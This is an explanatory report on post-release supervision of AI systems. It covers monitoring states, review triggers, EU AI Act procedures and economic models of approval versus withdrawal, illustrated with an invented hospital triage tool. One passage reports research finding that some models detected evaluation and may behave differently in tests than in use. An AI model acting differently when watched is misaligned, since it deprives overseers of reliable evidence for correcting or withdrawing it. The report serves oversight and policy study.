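# Supervising AI Systems After Release: Monitoring States, Triggers for Review, and the Evidence for Changing a System's Status

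## How supervision after release works

In supervision after release, people control an AI system while it is in use, based on how it behaves. Someone monitors the system, investigates when a result seems wrong, and then leaves the system alone, limits it or takes it out of service. The main alternative is approval before release, where nobody may use a system until an assessor has found it acceptable. A regulator can require both. Drug regulators have long supervised medicines on the market, and the European Union's AI Act extends the idea to AI systems.

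In an invented example, a company sells hospitals a triage tool for their emergency departments. When a patient arrives, a nurse enters the complaint, age, pulse, blood pressure and a few other facts, and the tool puts the patient in an urgent or a non-urgent queue. The nurse can overrule it. The tool's worst error is to miss an urgent case by putting a patient who needs urgent care in the non-urgent queue. Before release, the company tested the tool on old patient records and found that it missed 2% of the patients who needed urgent care. A hospital accepted that rate and began using the tool. The hospital now needs to know whether the rate is still 2%, and what to do if it is not.

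### Why testing before release cannot settle the matter

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects the reasons for monitoring AI systems once they are in use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants and on 87 papers, so it is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult but weaker evidence of how often each difficulty occurs.

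Developers run most tests in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce all the ways real users approach a system. An AI system can also give different answers to the same input, so a passed test is only a sample of what the system does. Rao and colleagues add that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests than in use. This concern applies far more to advanced language models than to a simple triage tool.

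The system may also change. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that a developer can update a clinical system's model, instructions or tools, and that a hospital can alter the record templates the system reads. After a large enough update, the old test results no longer describe the system in use. Some systems also keep learning after release, and the AI Act's preamble gives the risk this creates as a reason for monitoring (European Commission, *Recital 155*).

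Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how those inputs relate to the correct outputs, and it can happen even when nobody changes the software. If a clinic closes near a hospital that uses the system, and older patients start to arrive at the hospital, the inputs have drifted. A simple count of patients' ages would reveal this change. If a new infection makes a mild cough a sign of danger, the inputs may look much the same even though the correct outputs have changed. Detecting that would require data on patients' later outcomes.

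A tool that sorts hundreds of thousands of patients a year will have failures too rare for any practical test to have found. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for linking test evidence to deployment decisions, gives the number of failure-free trials needed to rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence. It takes 29 such trials to show that a system fails in at most one case in ten, and 2,995 to show that it fails in at most one in a thousand. Both figures assume that the test cases resemble the cases the system will handle in use, which drift makes doubtful.

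### From signal to state

Supervision is a loop that starts with a signal, which is information from the system's use that suggests something has changed or gone wrong. For example, a senior doctor at the hospital might recheck a sample of patient records each month and count the missed urgent cases. A high count would be a signal, as would a complaint from a family or a nurse's remark that she overrules the tool more often than she used to.

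A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires or allows someone to act when a signal meets it. The hospital might set the trigger at a certain number of missed cases in one month. When the count reaches that number, the hospital flags the tool, which means there is reason to look closer but nobody has yet found a fault. Reviewers then ask whether the rise is real, what caused it and how much harm it could do. While they work, the hospital can impose an interim measure, a temporary restriction such as having a nurse take a second look at every patient in the non-urgent queue. The reviewers then either close the flag or change the tool's monitoring state, the recorded status that determines what the hospital may do with the tool and how closely someone watches it. For instance, they might restrict the tool to adult patients. Monitoring then resumes under whatever state the review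 has left in place.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe much the same cycle. Overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and each intervention alters what they see next. One example is a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist who spots a wrong output overrides it, and clinical safety officers watch for patterns across many cases. If a pattern appears, a governance committee can limit the tool to certain groups of patients, or the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected uses and report to the vendor. The radiologist's correction protects one patient but doesn't change the tool's status. The safety officers can't find patterns in these corrections unless somebody passes them on.

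Drug safety monitoring offers some figures on how many flags are filtered out during review. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and its partners take a suspected new risk of a drug through six steps: detection, validation, confirmation, prioritisation, assessment and a recommendation for action. According to EMA's *Signal management* page, the outcome can range from a request for more data to an urgent safety restriction. In 2024, EMA reviewed 1,254 potential signals, and 39 of the signals it detected passed validation, according to figures relayed by Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences. National authorities in the EU contributed another 32, bringing the total assessed by the safety committee to 71. Fewer than half of these led to a change in the drug's information for doctors and patients. The proportions may not apply to AI, but they show why a flag should not be treated as a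 conclusion.

### State, trigger and evidence

Supervisors need to distinguish the state a system is in, the trigger that starts an inquiry, and the evidence that justifies moving the system to another state. For example, the hospital accepted in advance that the triage tool would miss two urgent cases in a hundred, so one missed case is almost no evidence that the rate has risen. It may still be an excellent reason to start an inquiry, especially if the patient died.

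A trigger can be sensitive, because a false alarm takes only some hours of a reviewer's time. Changing a tool's state is more disruptive. If the hospital withdraws a tool that works, urgent patients may wait longer while nurses sort the queue by hand. Changing a tool's state should therefore require stronger evidence than starting a review, except when the possible harm is so grave that the hospital cannot wait for that evidence and must use interim measures.

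Srivastava's R-BED scheme keeps separate records for the test result (the counts and their uncertainty), the assessment of what the result supports, and the decision on deployment. Passing a test does not by itself settle the assessment, nor does a favourable assessment by itself authorise use. Srivastava also insists that an absence of reported problems in an unmonitored part of the system leaves that part's safety unresolved. This rule is sound but easy to break. For example, a hospital that never rechecks its non-urgent patients will find no missed cases among them, and may wrongly conclude that there are none. The scheme is one independent researcher's proposal, and Srivastava says nobody has yet tested whether it improves decisions.

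Each change of state needs its own record, or nobody can later tell why it happened. In *State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement*, Agbedo and Qu (2026) tested such a record for network security software that moves between the states Monitor, Alert and Enforce. Each log entry names the actor, the evidence, and the states before and after the move. They ran 36 scripted scenarios under a formal procedure that checks every move, then again under a simulation of human operators. On a scale from 0 to 1, traceability, meaning whether someone could reconstruct the move afterwards, averaged 0.97 under the formal procedure and 0.47 under the simulated operators. No real operators took part, and the scoring rules differed somewhat between the two conditions. The experiment shows that such a log is workable but provides little evidence of how much it would improve traceability in practice.

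Some triggers don't depend on the system's behaviour. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for certificates that a regulator could suspend or revoke, lists four triggers: a material incident, a change to the system beyond its approved scope, a discovery that the original evidence was inaccurate or incomplete, and a new threshold set by regulators. Under such a rule, the triage tool could lose its permission if the old records behind the 2% figure turned out to contain wrong diagnoses, even if the tool missed no additional patients.

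### What monitors look at, and what they miss

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. The last column of the table applies each to the invented triage tool.

| Category | Question it answers | A possible signal from the triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of urgent cases it misses |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Minutes offline during a night shift |
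| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | How often nurses overrule it |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Tampering with the records it reads |
| Compliance | Does it meet the relevant laws and rules? | Use on patients outside its approved purpose |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Longer waits for one group of patients across many hospitals |

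A system can hold steady in one category and fail in another. If a triage tool keeps missing 2% of urgent cases but nurses come to trust it and stop overruling it, more patients are harmed, because the nurses used to catch some of the misses. Monitoring only the tool's error rate would not detect this.

The workshop participants found functionality hard to measure, although it looks like the simplest category. They wanted a baseline for each system and "deviation thresholds" around it that would trigger a review or a correction, and they described both as gaps in current practice. The triage tool has a baseline, its 2%, but it may lack a steady supply of correct answers to compare with. Such answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. When the tool marks a patient as urgent, a doctor examines her within minutes and discovers any mistake. The more dangerous error is to send an urgent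 patient to the non-urgent queue, and if she then goes home untreated, the hospital learns of it only if she comes back or someone else reports it.

In their position paper *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) say that monitoring of clinical AI is often manual, sporadic and reactive, and argue for replacing it with formal statistical tests. Using a second AI model to grade the first one's outputs can also save labour, but the grader can change too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends that monitors keep a fixed set of cases already labelled by clinicians and have the grader rescore them from time to time. A shift in those scores suggests that the grader has changed. Clinicians also have to review new cases, because a fixed set cannot show how well the grader scores outputs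 for current patients.

Automated monitors miss many incidents. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. They also note that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not), although mature high-risk industries collect them routinely. More sensitive monitors would catch more incidents but also raise more false alarms for people to sort through, and Sidhu and colleagues expect that balance to get harder as systems grow.

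### The provider's monitoring and the authority's surveillance

European law distinguishes post-market monitoring from market surveillance. The provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, carries out post-market monitoring. A public authority carries out market surveillance. The hospital has a separate role. Under the AI Act's definitions, found in the European Commission's *Article 3*, it is a deployer, an organisation that uses the system under its own authority.

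The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider of a high-risk system to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, and to check whether it still meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. This monitoring must be proportionate to the risk and follow a written plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance with a template for the plan. The rules for one large group of high-risk systems, those listed in the Act's Annex III, have been postponed and apply only from 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS describes in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

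An authority supervises a system from outside the company that provides it. In *Market surveillance*, Germany's Bundesnetzagentur describes this work as checking samples of products and their technical documents, following up complaints, and acting against systems that break the rules. An authority has a great advantage over the provider because it does not depend on sales of the product, but it sees far less of the system's daily use.

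Deployers hold much of the information needed to supervise a system after release. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides the work between developers, who track drift and the system's stability, and the organisations that adopt a professional tool, which judge whether it is safe in their own clinical work. The company that makes the triage tool can compare results from many hospitals and repair the software, but it learns what happened to patients only if the hospitals report it. A hospital knows what happened to many of its patients and can switch the tool off on its own site, but it cannot retrain the model or warn other customers with any authority. Article 72 reflects this dependence by naming deployers as a source of the provider's data. It is less settled who should act when the data suggest a problem. One participant in the NIST workshops asked, "If anything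 is found, who can act on it?", and Rao and colleagues list the question among those still open.

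## Approval before release and supervision after it compared

Approval before release puts the burden of proof on the company. Under supervision after release, someone else, usually a regulator or a customer, has to find grounds for restricting the system. When evidence is limited, a system therefore stays off the market under approval but stays on it under supervision.

Tests also provide evidence early, while the fuller evidence from use comes only once people depend on the system. If a regulator holds the hospital's triage tool back for a year of trials, patients whom the tool would have moved up the queue wait longer during that year. Starting at once avoids that delay, but urgent patients whom the tool sends to the wrong queue wait too long while the hospital learns how well it works.

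Some mistakes in approving or adopting AI tools are easier to undo than others. A regulator can later approve a tool it wrongly refused, but this cannot undo the effects on patients who went without it. If a hospital adopts a tool it should have rejected, it can switch the tool off, unless it has already dismissed the nurses who used to prioritize patients. The EU's AI Act and the American rules for drugs and aircraft combine approval before release with supervision after it, and economists have tried to work out how much of each a society should want.

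### A model with three cutoffs

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, treat the release of a risky product as two decisions made under uncertainty. The product is either good or bad for society, but nobody knows which, and q is the probability, on present evidence, that it is good. Before release, someone pays for tests, whose results raise or lower q. After release, the product brings a steady benefit if it is good and a steady loss if it is bad. Nobody observes the benefit or loss directly, but experience with the product continues to change q, perhaps faster or slower than the tests did.

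Henry and colleagues first ask what a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would do. The planner needs three cutoffs:

- The abandonment cutoff, s*. If q falls this low during testing, the planner gives up on the product.
- The adoption cutoff, S*. If q rises this high during testing, the planner releases it.
- The withdrawal cutoff, z*. If q falls this low after release, the planner takes the product off the market for good.

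The planner keeps testing while q lies between s* and S*. The withdrawal cutoff, z*, always lies between s* and S* or equals one of them. If z* were above S*, the planner would withdraw the product at the moment of releasing it, and if z* were below s*, the planner would abandon products during testing that were worth releasing.

### Why adopting and withdrawing need different evidence

Suppose a product brings a benefit of 1 a year if it is good and a loss of 9 a year if it is bad, and let q be the planner's probability that it is good. If the planner had to release it forever or not at all, releasing it would have an expected value of q − 9(1 − q) per year, which is zero when q is 0.9. This break-even belief equals the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the benefit, so a loss of 99 would raise it to 0.99.

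The planner should withdraw the product only when q falls to z*, which is lower than 0.9. Keeping the product in use yields information, and the planner can still withdraw it later if the news gets worse. Withdrawal is final in this model, so a planner who withdraws the product loses the chance to learn that it was good after all.

The size of the gap depends on how fast people learn. Write r for the discount rate, which measures how much less a future benefit counts than a present one, and μ for the speed at which use reveals the truth. If x stands for √(1 + 4r/μ), Henry and colleagues' formula for the cutoff becomes, in this example:

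z* / (1 − z*) = 9 × (x − 1) / (x + 1)

The last fraction is always below 1, so z* is always below 0.9. If r/μ is 2, the fraction is one half and z* is about 0.82. If people learn faster, so that r/μ is 0.75, the fraction is one third and z* is 0.75. The table uses the slower case, where r/μ is 2, and compares a permanent release with one that the planner can reverse. A value of 0.5 means the release is worth as much as a guaranteed benefit of 0.5 every year.

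| Belief that the product is good | Value if it stays in use for ever | Value if the planner withdraws it at 0.82 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −1.00 | 0 (withdrawn at once) |
| 0.85 | −0.50 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

In the row for 0.90, the extra value comes from the planner's ability to withdraw a bad product, which prevents half of its discounted losses. The planner will also sometimes withdraw a good product by mistake after a run of bad luck, which loses a quarter of its discounted benefits. The total is 0.9 × 0.75 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 9, or about 0.23.

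If q is 0.85 for a product already on the market, the planner leaves it there. If the product is still in testing, and further tests are cheap and informative, the planner keeps testing, because that may settle the matter without exposing the public. The same evidence can therefore justify keeping a product in use without justifying its release. The strength of the new evidence needed also differs. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.95 takes results that are 19 times as likely if the product is good as if it is bad. Lowering q from 0.95 to 0.82 takes results that are only about four times as likely if the product is bad as if it is good.

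In the model, S* can lie below 0.9. When tests are expensive or provide little information, S* moves down towards z*, and the planner may release a product at 0.85 even though a permanent release would do harm on average. This is the best theoretical argument for relying on supervision, but it depends entirely on learning after release. As μ falls towards zero, z* rises to 0.9 and the advantage disappears. A hospital that never rechecks its non-urgent patients therefore cannot use this argument to justify keeping a doubtful tool running.

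### Liability, withdrawal orders and authorisation

A firm's incentives differ from the planner's. In the model, it earns the same profit whether the product is good or bad, so without regulation it would release the product immediately and never withdraw it. Henry and colleagues compare three ways of changing this.

With liability, the firm pays a charge for as long as a bad product is on the market. Suppose the firm earns 0.5 a year from the product in the example, and other people receive the rest of the benefit when the product is good. A charge of 9.5 would make the firm bear the whole social loss of 9. But because the firm gains only half of the social benefit, it would withdraw the product when the believed probability that it is good fell to 0.9, while society would prefer withdrawal at 0.82. A charge of 5 corrects this, because the firm then stands to gain 0.5 or lose 4.5, which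 are half of society's gain and loss. But halving the stakes also halves the firm's reason to pay for tests, so it abandons some promising products too soon and releases others after too little testing. Henry and colleagues show that when other people share in the benefit, the best charge is below the full harm, and that even this charge does not eliminate either error.

Under a withdrawal order, the firm keeps the profits it earns before the regulator removes the product. This makes release worth more to the firm than under a liability charge that leads to withdrawal at the same point, so the firm tests for longer before giving up on the product. If testing is cheap, the firm also releases on weaker evidence than it would under liability.

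Under authorisation, the regulator sets the cutoffs for adoption and withdrawal, but the firm still decides when to stop paying for tests. If the firm captures nearly all the benefit, it spends too long testing poor products, and the regulator can discourage this with stricter cutoffs. If most of the benefit goes to others, the firm stops testing too soon, and the regulator should set both cutoffs below the planner's ideal.

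A regulator with all three tools should use liability when the benefit to others is small and drop it when that benefit is large. Governments did something similar with COVID-19 vaccines when they granted the manufacturers legal indemnity. The argument applies to AI only if the benefits that AI companies cannot charge for are large, and the model gives no way to measure them. It also assumes that the regulator cannot pay for tests. With unlimited subsidies for testing, the regulator could reach the ideal outcome without lowering any standard.

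### When a release is costly to undo

Henry and colleagues assume that withdrawal costs nothing. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, add a withdrawal cost, k. In their model, one period of use reveals exactly how good or bad an activity is, and the regulator can then order the firm to undo it. If the firm would profit from the activity, the regulator should block it in advance only when its expected net benefit to society is negative and k is above a certain threshold.

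For example, suppose a product has an 80% chance of bringing a benefit of 1 per period and a 20% chance of bringing a loss of 9, and that the time after the review counts ten times as much as the time before it. On average the product loses 1 per period. But if the regulator allows it and, when it turns out bad, undoes the release at a cost of k, the expected total is 0.8 × 11 − 0.2 × (9 + k), or 7 − 0.2k. The regulator should therefore allow the product only if k is below 35. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that this threshold rises when the future counts for more and when the effects are more uncertain, because information is then more valuable.

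Later review can deter a firm from starting a project that would benefit society on average, if the firm expects to bear the cost of undoing it. The regulator could compensate the firm, promise not to reopen the case, or promise to apply a lenient standard. The promise of leniency is the hardest to enforce, because outsiders can see whether a regulator has reopened a case but not exactly which standard it applied. Later review also leads some firms to behave better while it is pending.

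Firms can also raise k themselves. Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove that firms will make reversal costlier than is best for society if the regulator considers only what is best at the time of the review. Their main example is Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, which American and European regulators cleared in 2014. Six years later the US Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook for anticompetitive behaviour. In the meantime, Facebook had begun to integrate the two platforms, which would make a break-up more expensive. An AI company could do the same by building its triage tool deep into a hospital's records system. A regulator who plans to rely on withdrawal should therefore make sure before release that removal is practical, for instance by requiring hospitals to maintain a manual procedure.

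### Who looks for the harm

Supervision works only if someone finds the harm, and *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) studies whether that should be the firm or the regulator. In its model, a firm divides its resources between developing a product and investigating the product's possible harms, so a firm that investigates more is less likely to succeed in developing anything. The paper mentions OpenAI, which promised a team working on long-term risks a fifth of the company's computing resources, did not deliver them, and later disbanded the team.

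The regulator in the model can act only once the product is on sale. It can investigate, fine the firm if it finds harm, or ban the product. It weighs the gain to consumers against the harm but ignores the firm's profit, which makes it more cautious than society should be. Figueroa and colleagues work out when the law should let such a regulator ban a product without proof of harm. Suppose consumers gain 1 from a product and the firm also gains 1:

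- If the expected harm is below 1, the power makes no difference, because the regulator would allow the product anyway.
- If the expected harm is between 1 and 2, the law should forbid such bans, because the regulator would use them against products that benefit society overall.
- If the expected harm is above 2, the law should permit them, and fines for known harm should take the firm's whole profit.

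These rules lead the regulator to the right decisions, but they remove the firm's reason to look for harm. When the expected harm is below 2, a product with unknown harm stays on sale, so discovering harm can only expose the firm to a fine. When the expected harm is above 2, a firm could avoid a ban by showing that the actual harm is tolerable, but the fine would then take everything it earned.

The law can restore a firm's incentive to investigate if the expected harm exceeds the consumers' gain. It has to permit bans without proof while keeping fines below the maximum, so that a firm that investigates can escape the ban and still make money. However, this makes the regulator's decisions worse. In one of Figueroa and colleagues' numerical examples, with expected harm of about 2, the best compromise lowers the regulator's chance of discovering the harm from 76% to 57%, and the firm spends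 42% of its resources looking for it. In their examples with expected harm of 1.49 or less, the loss from distorting the regulator's decisions outweighs the benefit of the firm's investigation.

Two competing firms each spend less on investigating harm than a monopolist would, because a firm that diverts resources to this work may lose the market. The two together may still be more likely than a monopolist to find the harm if luck largely determines which firm wins, but they may both stop investigating if luck matters little.

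Figueroa and colleagues assume that a product does no harm while the regulator investigates it. This assumption fits poorly with an AI system that has many users, because the system may keep causing harm throughout the investigation. Dropping the assumption would strengthen the case for interim measures and for making the firm investigate before release.

### Setting a rule early and checking it late

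A regulator can set a requirement that applies before release and check compliance only afterwards. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) separates when a rule applies from when someone checks compliance. It distinguishes three stages: before training, after training but before use, and after use has begun. The middle stage hardly exists for human judgement, because nobody can write down in advance everything a loan officer will decide. A regulator can, however, test a trained algorithm before anyone uses it.

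The main example is a lender choosing between a risky and a cautious lending model. The lender's training data contain a clue about the economy. In three cases out of four, the data suggest good times, which then arrive with a probability of two thirds. In the remaining quarter of cases, the data show that bad times are certain. The regulator wants the risky model when the data suggest good times and the cautious one when they show bad times, but the lender prefers the risky model either way. The regulator can impose a heavy penalty, and inspecting the trained model and its data costs c.

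| Regulation | Regulator's expected result | Lender's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 |
| Ban on the risky model before training | 2 | 2.5 |
| Penalty for every bad outcome | 2 | 2.5 |
| Rule on the choice of model, checked before use | 2.75 − c | 3.75 |
| Same rule, checked only after a bad outcome | 2.75 − c/4 | 3.75 |

The ban is too rigid because it applies whatever the data show. The penalty punishes bad luck, so the lender becomes cautious even when the data look good. A rule about which model to choose given the data avoids both problems. If the regulator inspects the lender's choice only when the lender has used the risky model and bad times have followed, it needs to inspect only a quarter of the time, because the threat of a penalty makes the lender follow the rule in the other cases.

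A health regulator could likewise require the company to test the triage tool on records from several kinds of hospital before release, and inspect the test files only if missed cases rise. The company would have to preserve the files, and the penalty would have to be large enough to deter cheating. Gillis and colleagues accept that when a regulator has limited ability to punish afterwards, it should check before use. Checking late also does not protect patients harmed before the regulator opens the files, so it suits errors that a hospital can catch after a few cases better than errors that harm thousands of people at once.

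### The case for approving frontier AI

*Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal modelled on aircraft certification, would require approval for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Before training, the developer would need an authorisation covering its plans and security. During training, the regulator and the developer would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating how the developer may deploy the model and what the developer must do afterwards.

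The proposal gives several reasons why approval could work. Developers already build models in standard stages at which a regulator could step in. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, so there would be few models to examine. Approval would also make companies reveal what they know about their models, and checks during development could protect the models from theft.

It also describes a disaster that supervision could not prevent. In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of a common drug after testing only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people had died by the time inspectors recovered the remaining stock. A toxicity test before sale would have revealed the problem. The following year, Congress required evidence of safety before new drugs could be sold. In terms of the three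 cutoffs, a cheap test that can expose a grave harm should come before release.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has studied the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), doubts that the drug approval model transfers easily to AI. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) defines approval regulation as compulsory experiments combined with a veto. He argues that for it to work, the regulator must be able to say what the product is, who makes it, which harms to count, and whether the company has carried out the experiments. A drug is a particular molecule, but an AI model may have many cheaply adapted versions, and it is unclear which would count as new products. If small laboratories can make powerful versions, there may be too many for a regulator to find, let alone test.

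Carpenter's objection about unknown harms is more fundamental, because a regulator cannot estimate the probability or severity of a harm that nobody has thought of. Doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and know how to count and measure it, but nobody has a list of harms from advanced AI that are as well understood. *Certified Safe* also names the lack of a complete list of requirements, and of reliable experiments to test them, among its main challenges. Until developers and regulators have both, a certificate could give the public more confidence than the tests support.

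Aviation offers only qualified support for certification before release. *Certified Safe* credits certification with the safety of American commercial flying, which has had two deaths since 2010. That figure leaves out the crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, a model the Federal Aviation Administration had certified. Henry and colleagues describe that certification system as lenient, citing a government audit that found one manufacturer had approved about 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. An AI regulator that relied on developers' expertise could also end up letting them approve much of their own work.

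Even so, Carpenter does not reject approval. He suggests starting with a lighter requirement, such as registration or reports of harmful events, to learn what a stricter system would need. Approval also gives a regulator lasting influence over a company that will need permission for its next product, though that influence weakens once a product is on sale. Carpenter cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. A regulator that wants evidence from a product's use should therefore decide who will collect it, and by when, before approving the product.

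### The case for liability

Under liability, the regulator does not have to decide in advance which tests matter, because the company pays for whatever harm results and can choose the cheapest way to prevent it. Henry and colleagues point out that liability also requires less expert knowledge inside government and makes it harder for an industry to capture its regulator. In their model, full liability alone produces the ideal outcome when nobody but the firm benefits from a good product. Figueroa and colleagues cite Steven Shavell's 1992 result that strict liability, under which a firm pays for harm whether or not it was careless, leads firms to find out about risks when they can obtain conclusive evidence at a fixed cost.

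The main weakness of liability is that a company can pay no more than it has. If a firm worth $10 billion causes $100 billion of harm, at least nine tenths of the cost falls on other people, and the firm had no financial reason to prevent that part. Liability is therefore least effective for the disasters that most worry supporters of frontier AI approval. Victims may also be unable to show that an AI system caused their loss. Requiring insurance could increase the amount a company can pay, but insurers would face the same lack of data about harms that troubles Carpenter.

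Approval can also conflict with liability, because a company may argue that a regulator's approval of its product should protect it from lawsuits. The US Supreme Court sided with the maker of an approved medical device in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), but held in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) that FDA approval of a drug's label did not protect the manufacturer. A law that introduced approval for AI would have to specify whether approval protects companies from lawsuits, or they would not know how much legal risk they still carried.

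### Where AI departs from the models

In the model with three cutoffs, withdrawing a system prevents further harm but does not repair past harm. If the triage tool misses a stroke, the damage to that patient may be permanent, but switching the tool off protects later patients. Some harms would continue after withdrawal, for example if an AI system had helped someone make and release a dangerous virus. If all future loss became unavoidable at release, the option to withdraw would be worth nothing. In the worked example, release would then require a belief of at least 0.9, and cheap tests would raise that requirement. Harm that withdrawal cannot stop is therefore a strong argument for requiring approval before release, but only for systems that could plausibly cause such harm.

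The models also assume that a product is permanently good or bad, so evidence about it never goes out of date. With AI systems, updates and drift can make evidence from both tests and use obsolete. This weakens a one-time approval more than continuing supervision, though a supervisor also has to discount old data. But developers can often repair software. Figueroa and colleagues deliberately study products that a firm cannot easily modify, such as asbestos, where the regulator largely chooses between a ban and permission with a fine. For many AI systems, a regulator can instead require a correction or a narrower use, which makes acting on early warnings less disruptive.

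The comparison changes most when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone can then run a copy. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can cut off access in minutes, but it cannot recall published weights that others have copied. In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's terms, the cost of undoing the release is then practically unlimited. Their analysis still favours publication if the expected benefits to society exceed the expected harms. If the expected harms are greater, a promise to monitor the model and withdraw it later cannot justify publication. The same AI model could therefore pass the test for use on the company's servers but fail the test for publication.

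Approval at the point of release also has gaps. A thief could copy the weights before the regulator decides, and a company could use a powerful model internally without applying to release it. *Certified Safe* tries to close these gaps by starting oversight before training. That helps only with developers the regulator can find and control, and Carpenter warns that developers may be able to build new models without anyone outside noticing.

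## The states a released system can be in

Every system in use has a monitoring state, even if nobody has written it down. Writing it down achieves little on its own. If a hospital marks its triage tool as "flagged" in a spreadsheet, and no nurse, manager or supplier then has to do anything differently, the word is only a label. A status has force when the rules behind it answer six questions:

- Who may set it?
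- On what ground?
- What duties does it bring, and for whom?
- Who has to hear about it?
- When does it lapse if nobody acts?
- How can someone end it or replace it with another?

The rules for when a state lapses or ends determine who gains from delay. If flags at the hospital lapse after 30 days, a manager who would rather not investigate the tool only has to wait. If a flag stays until a reviewer closes it, a supplier's sound tool may stay flagged for a year because the reviewer is busy. The hospital can avoid both outcomes by giving the reviewer a deadline and deciding in advance what happens to the tool if the reviewer misses it.

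The EU's AI Act has no single list of states, but several of its procedures change the legal position of a released system or model. Some of these procedures answer the six questions better than others.

### The scientific panel's alerts

The Act's closest equivalent to a flag is the "qualified alert" for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can send an alert to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Under *Article 90* of the Act, the panel needs only a reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must give the facts, the panel's reasons and a contact point at the provider.

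The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for issuing and handling alerts. Because an alert can have serious consequences for a provider, a majority of the panel's members (at least 31 of 60) must vote for it. The panel can later correct or withdraw it. Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. It can also ask the panel for more information, and the alert then does not count as complete until the panel answers.

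An alert can lead to the use of powers under Articles 91 to 93. Article 91 allows the Commission to demand documents and information from the provider. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model, and the Commission may appoint panel members to help. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the provider comply with the Act, reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern about it, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk. The provider then has further duties, including risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains.

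An alert therefore has a clear author, a clear ground and a short deadline, but it imposes no duty on the provider by itself. *Recital 163* of the AI Act says alerts will "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but Article 90 only permits the European Commission to act. The AI Office must decide whether to do so. It must give reasons if it refuses to obtain information that the panel has requested, but the implementing regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert. It must inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states have seats, before it uses its powers. Neither the Act nor the implementing regulation requires anyone to tell the companies that have built products on the model.

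Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on these alerts for a year, until its full investigative powers began in August 2026. But it appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so alerts were possible only in the last two months of that period. It is unclear whether the panel has issued one since. The implementing regulation does not name alerts among the documents that the panel's secretariat must publish, so the lack of a well-known case is weak evidence that none has been issued.

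### Restrictions by national authorities

For most AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them, the main procedure is national. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, it starts when a market surveillance authority has "sufficient reason" to consider that a system puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. The authority must then check whether the system complies with the Act. Suppose it finds that the triage tool does not:

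1. The authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the tool within 15 working days at most. Other EU product law may set a shorter limit.
2. If the company does not do enough in that time, the authority restricts or bans the tool in its own country, or has it withdrawn or recalled. It notifies the Commission and the other member states.
3. The Commission and the other countries' authorities have three months to object. If nobody does, the law treats the measure as justified, and the other authorities must make sure that suitable restrictions apply in their countries too. The period is only 30 days if the company has broken one of the Act's outright prohibitions.

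If someone does object, Article 81 sends the dispute to the Commission, which decides whether the measure is justified.

In an uncontested case, a company that does nothing could therefore keep selling the tool in other countries for almost four months after the finding. The time before the finding could be much longer, because Article 79 sets no deadline for the authority's check, and the article gives the authority no power to restrict the tool during the check. The measures that the Act calls "provisional" come after the finding and are not interim measures. They are provisional because other countries may still object to them.

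Article 79 requires the authority's notification to state how long a restriction will last, but it sets no maximum and does not describe how a company that has repaired its tool can have the restriction lifted. The company keeps its procedural rights under the EU's general law on market surveillance.

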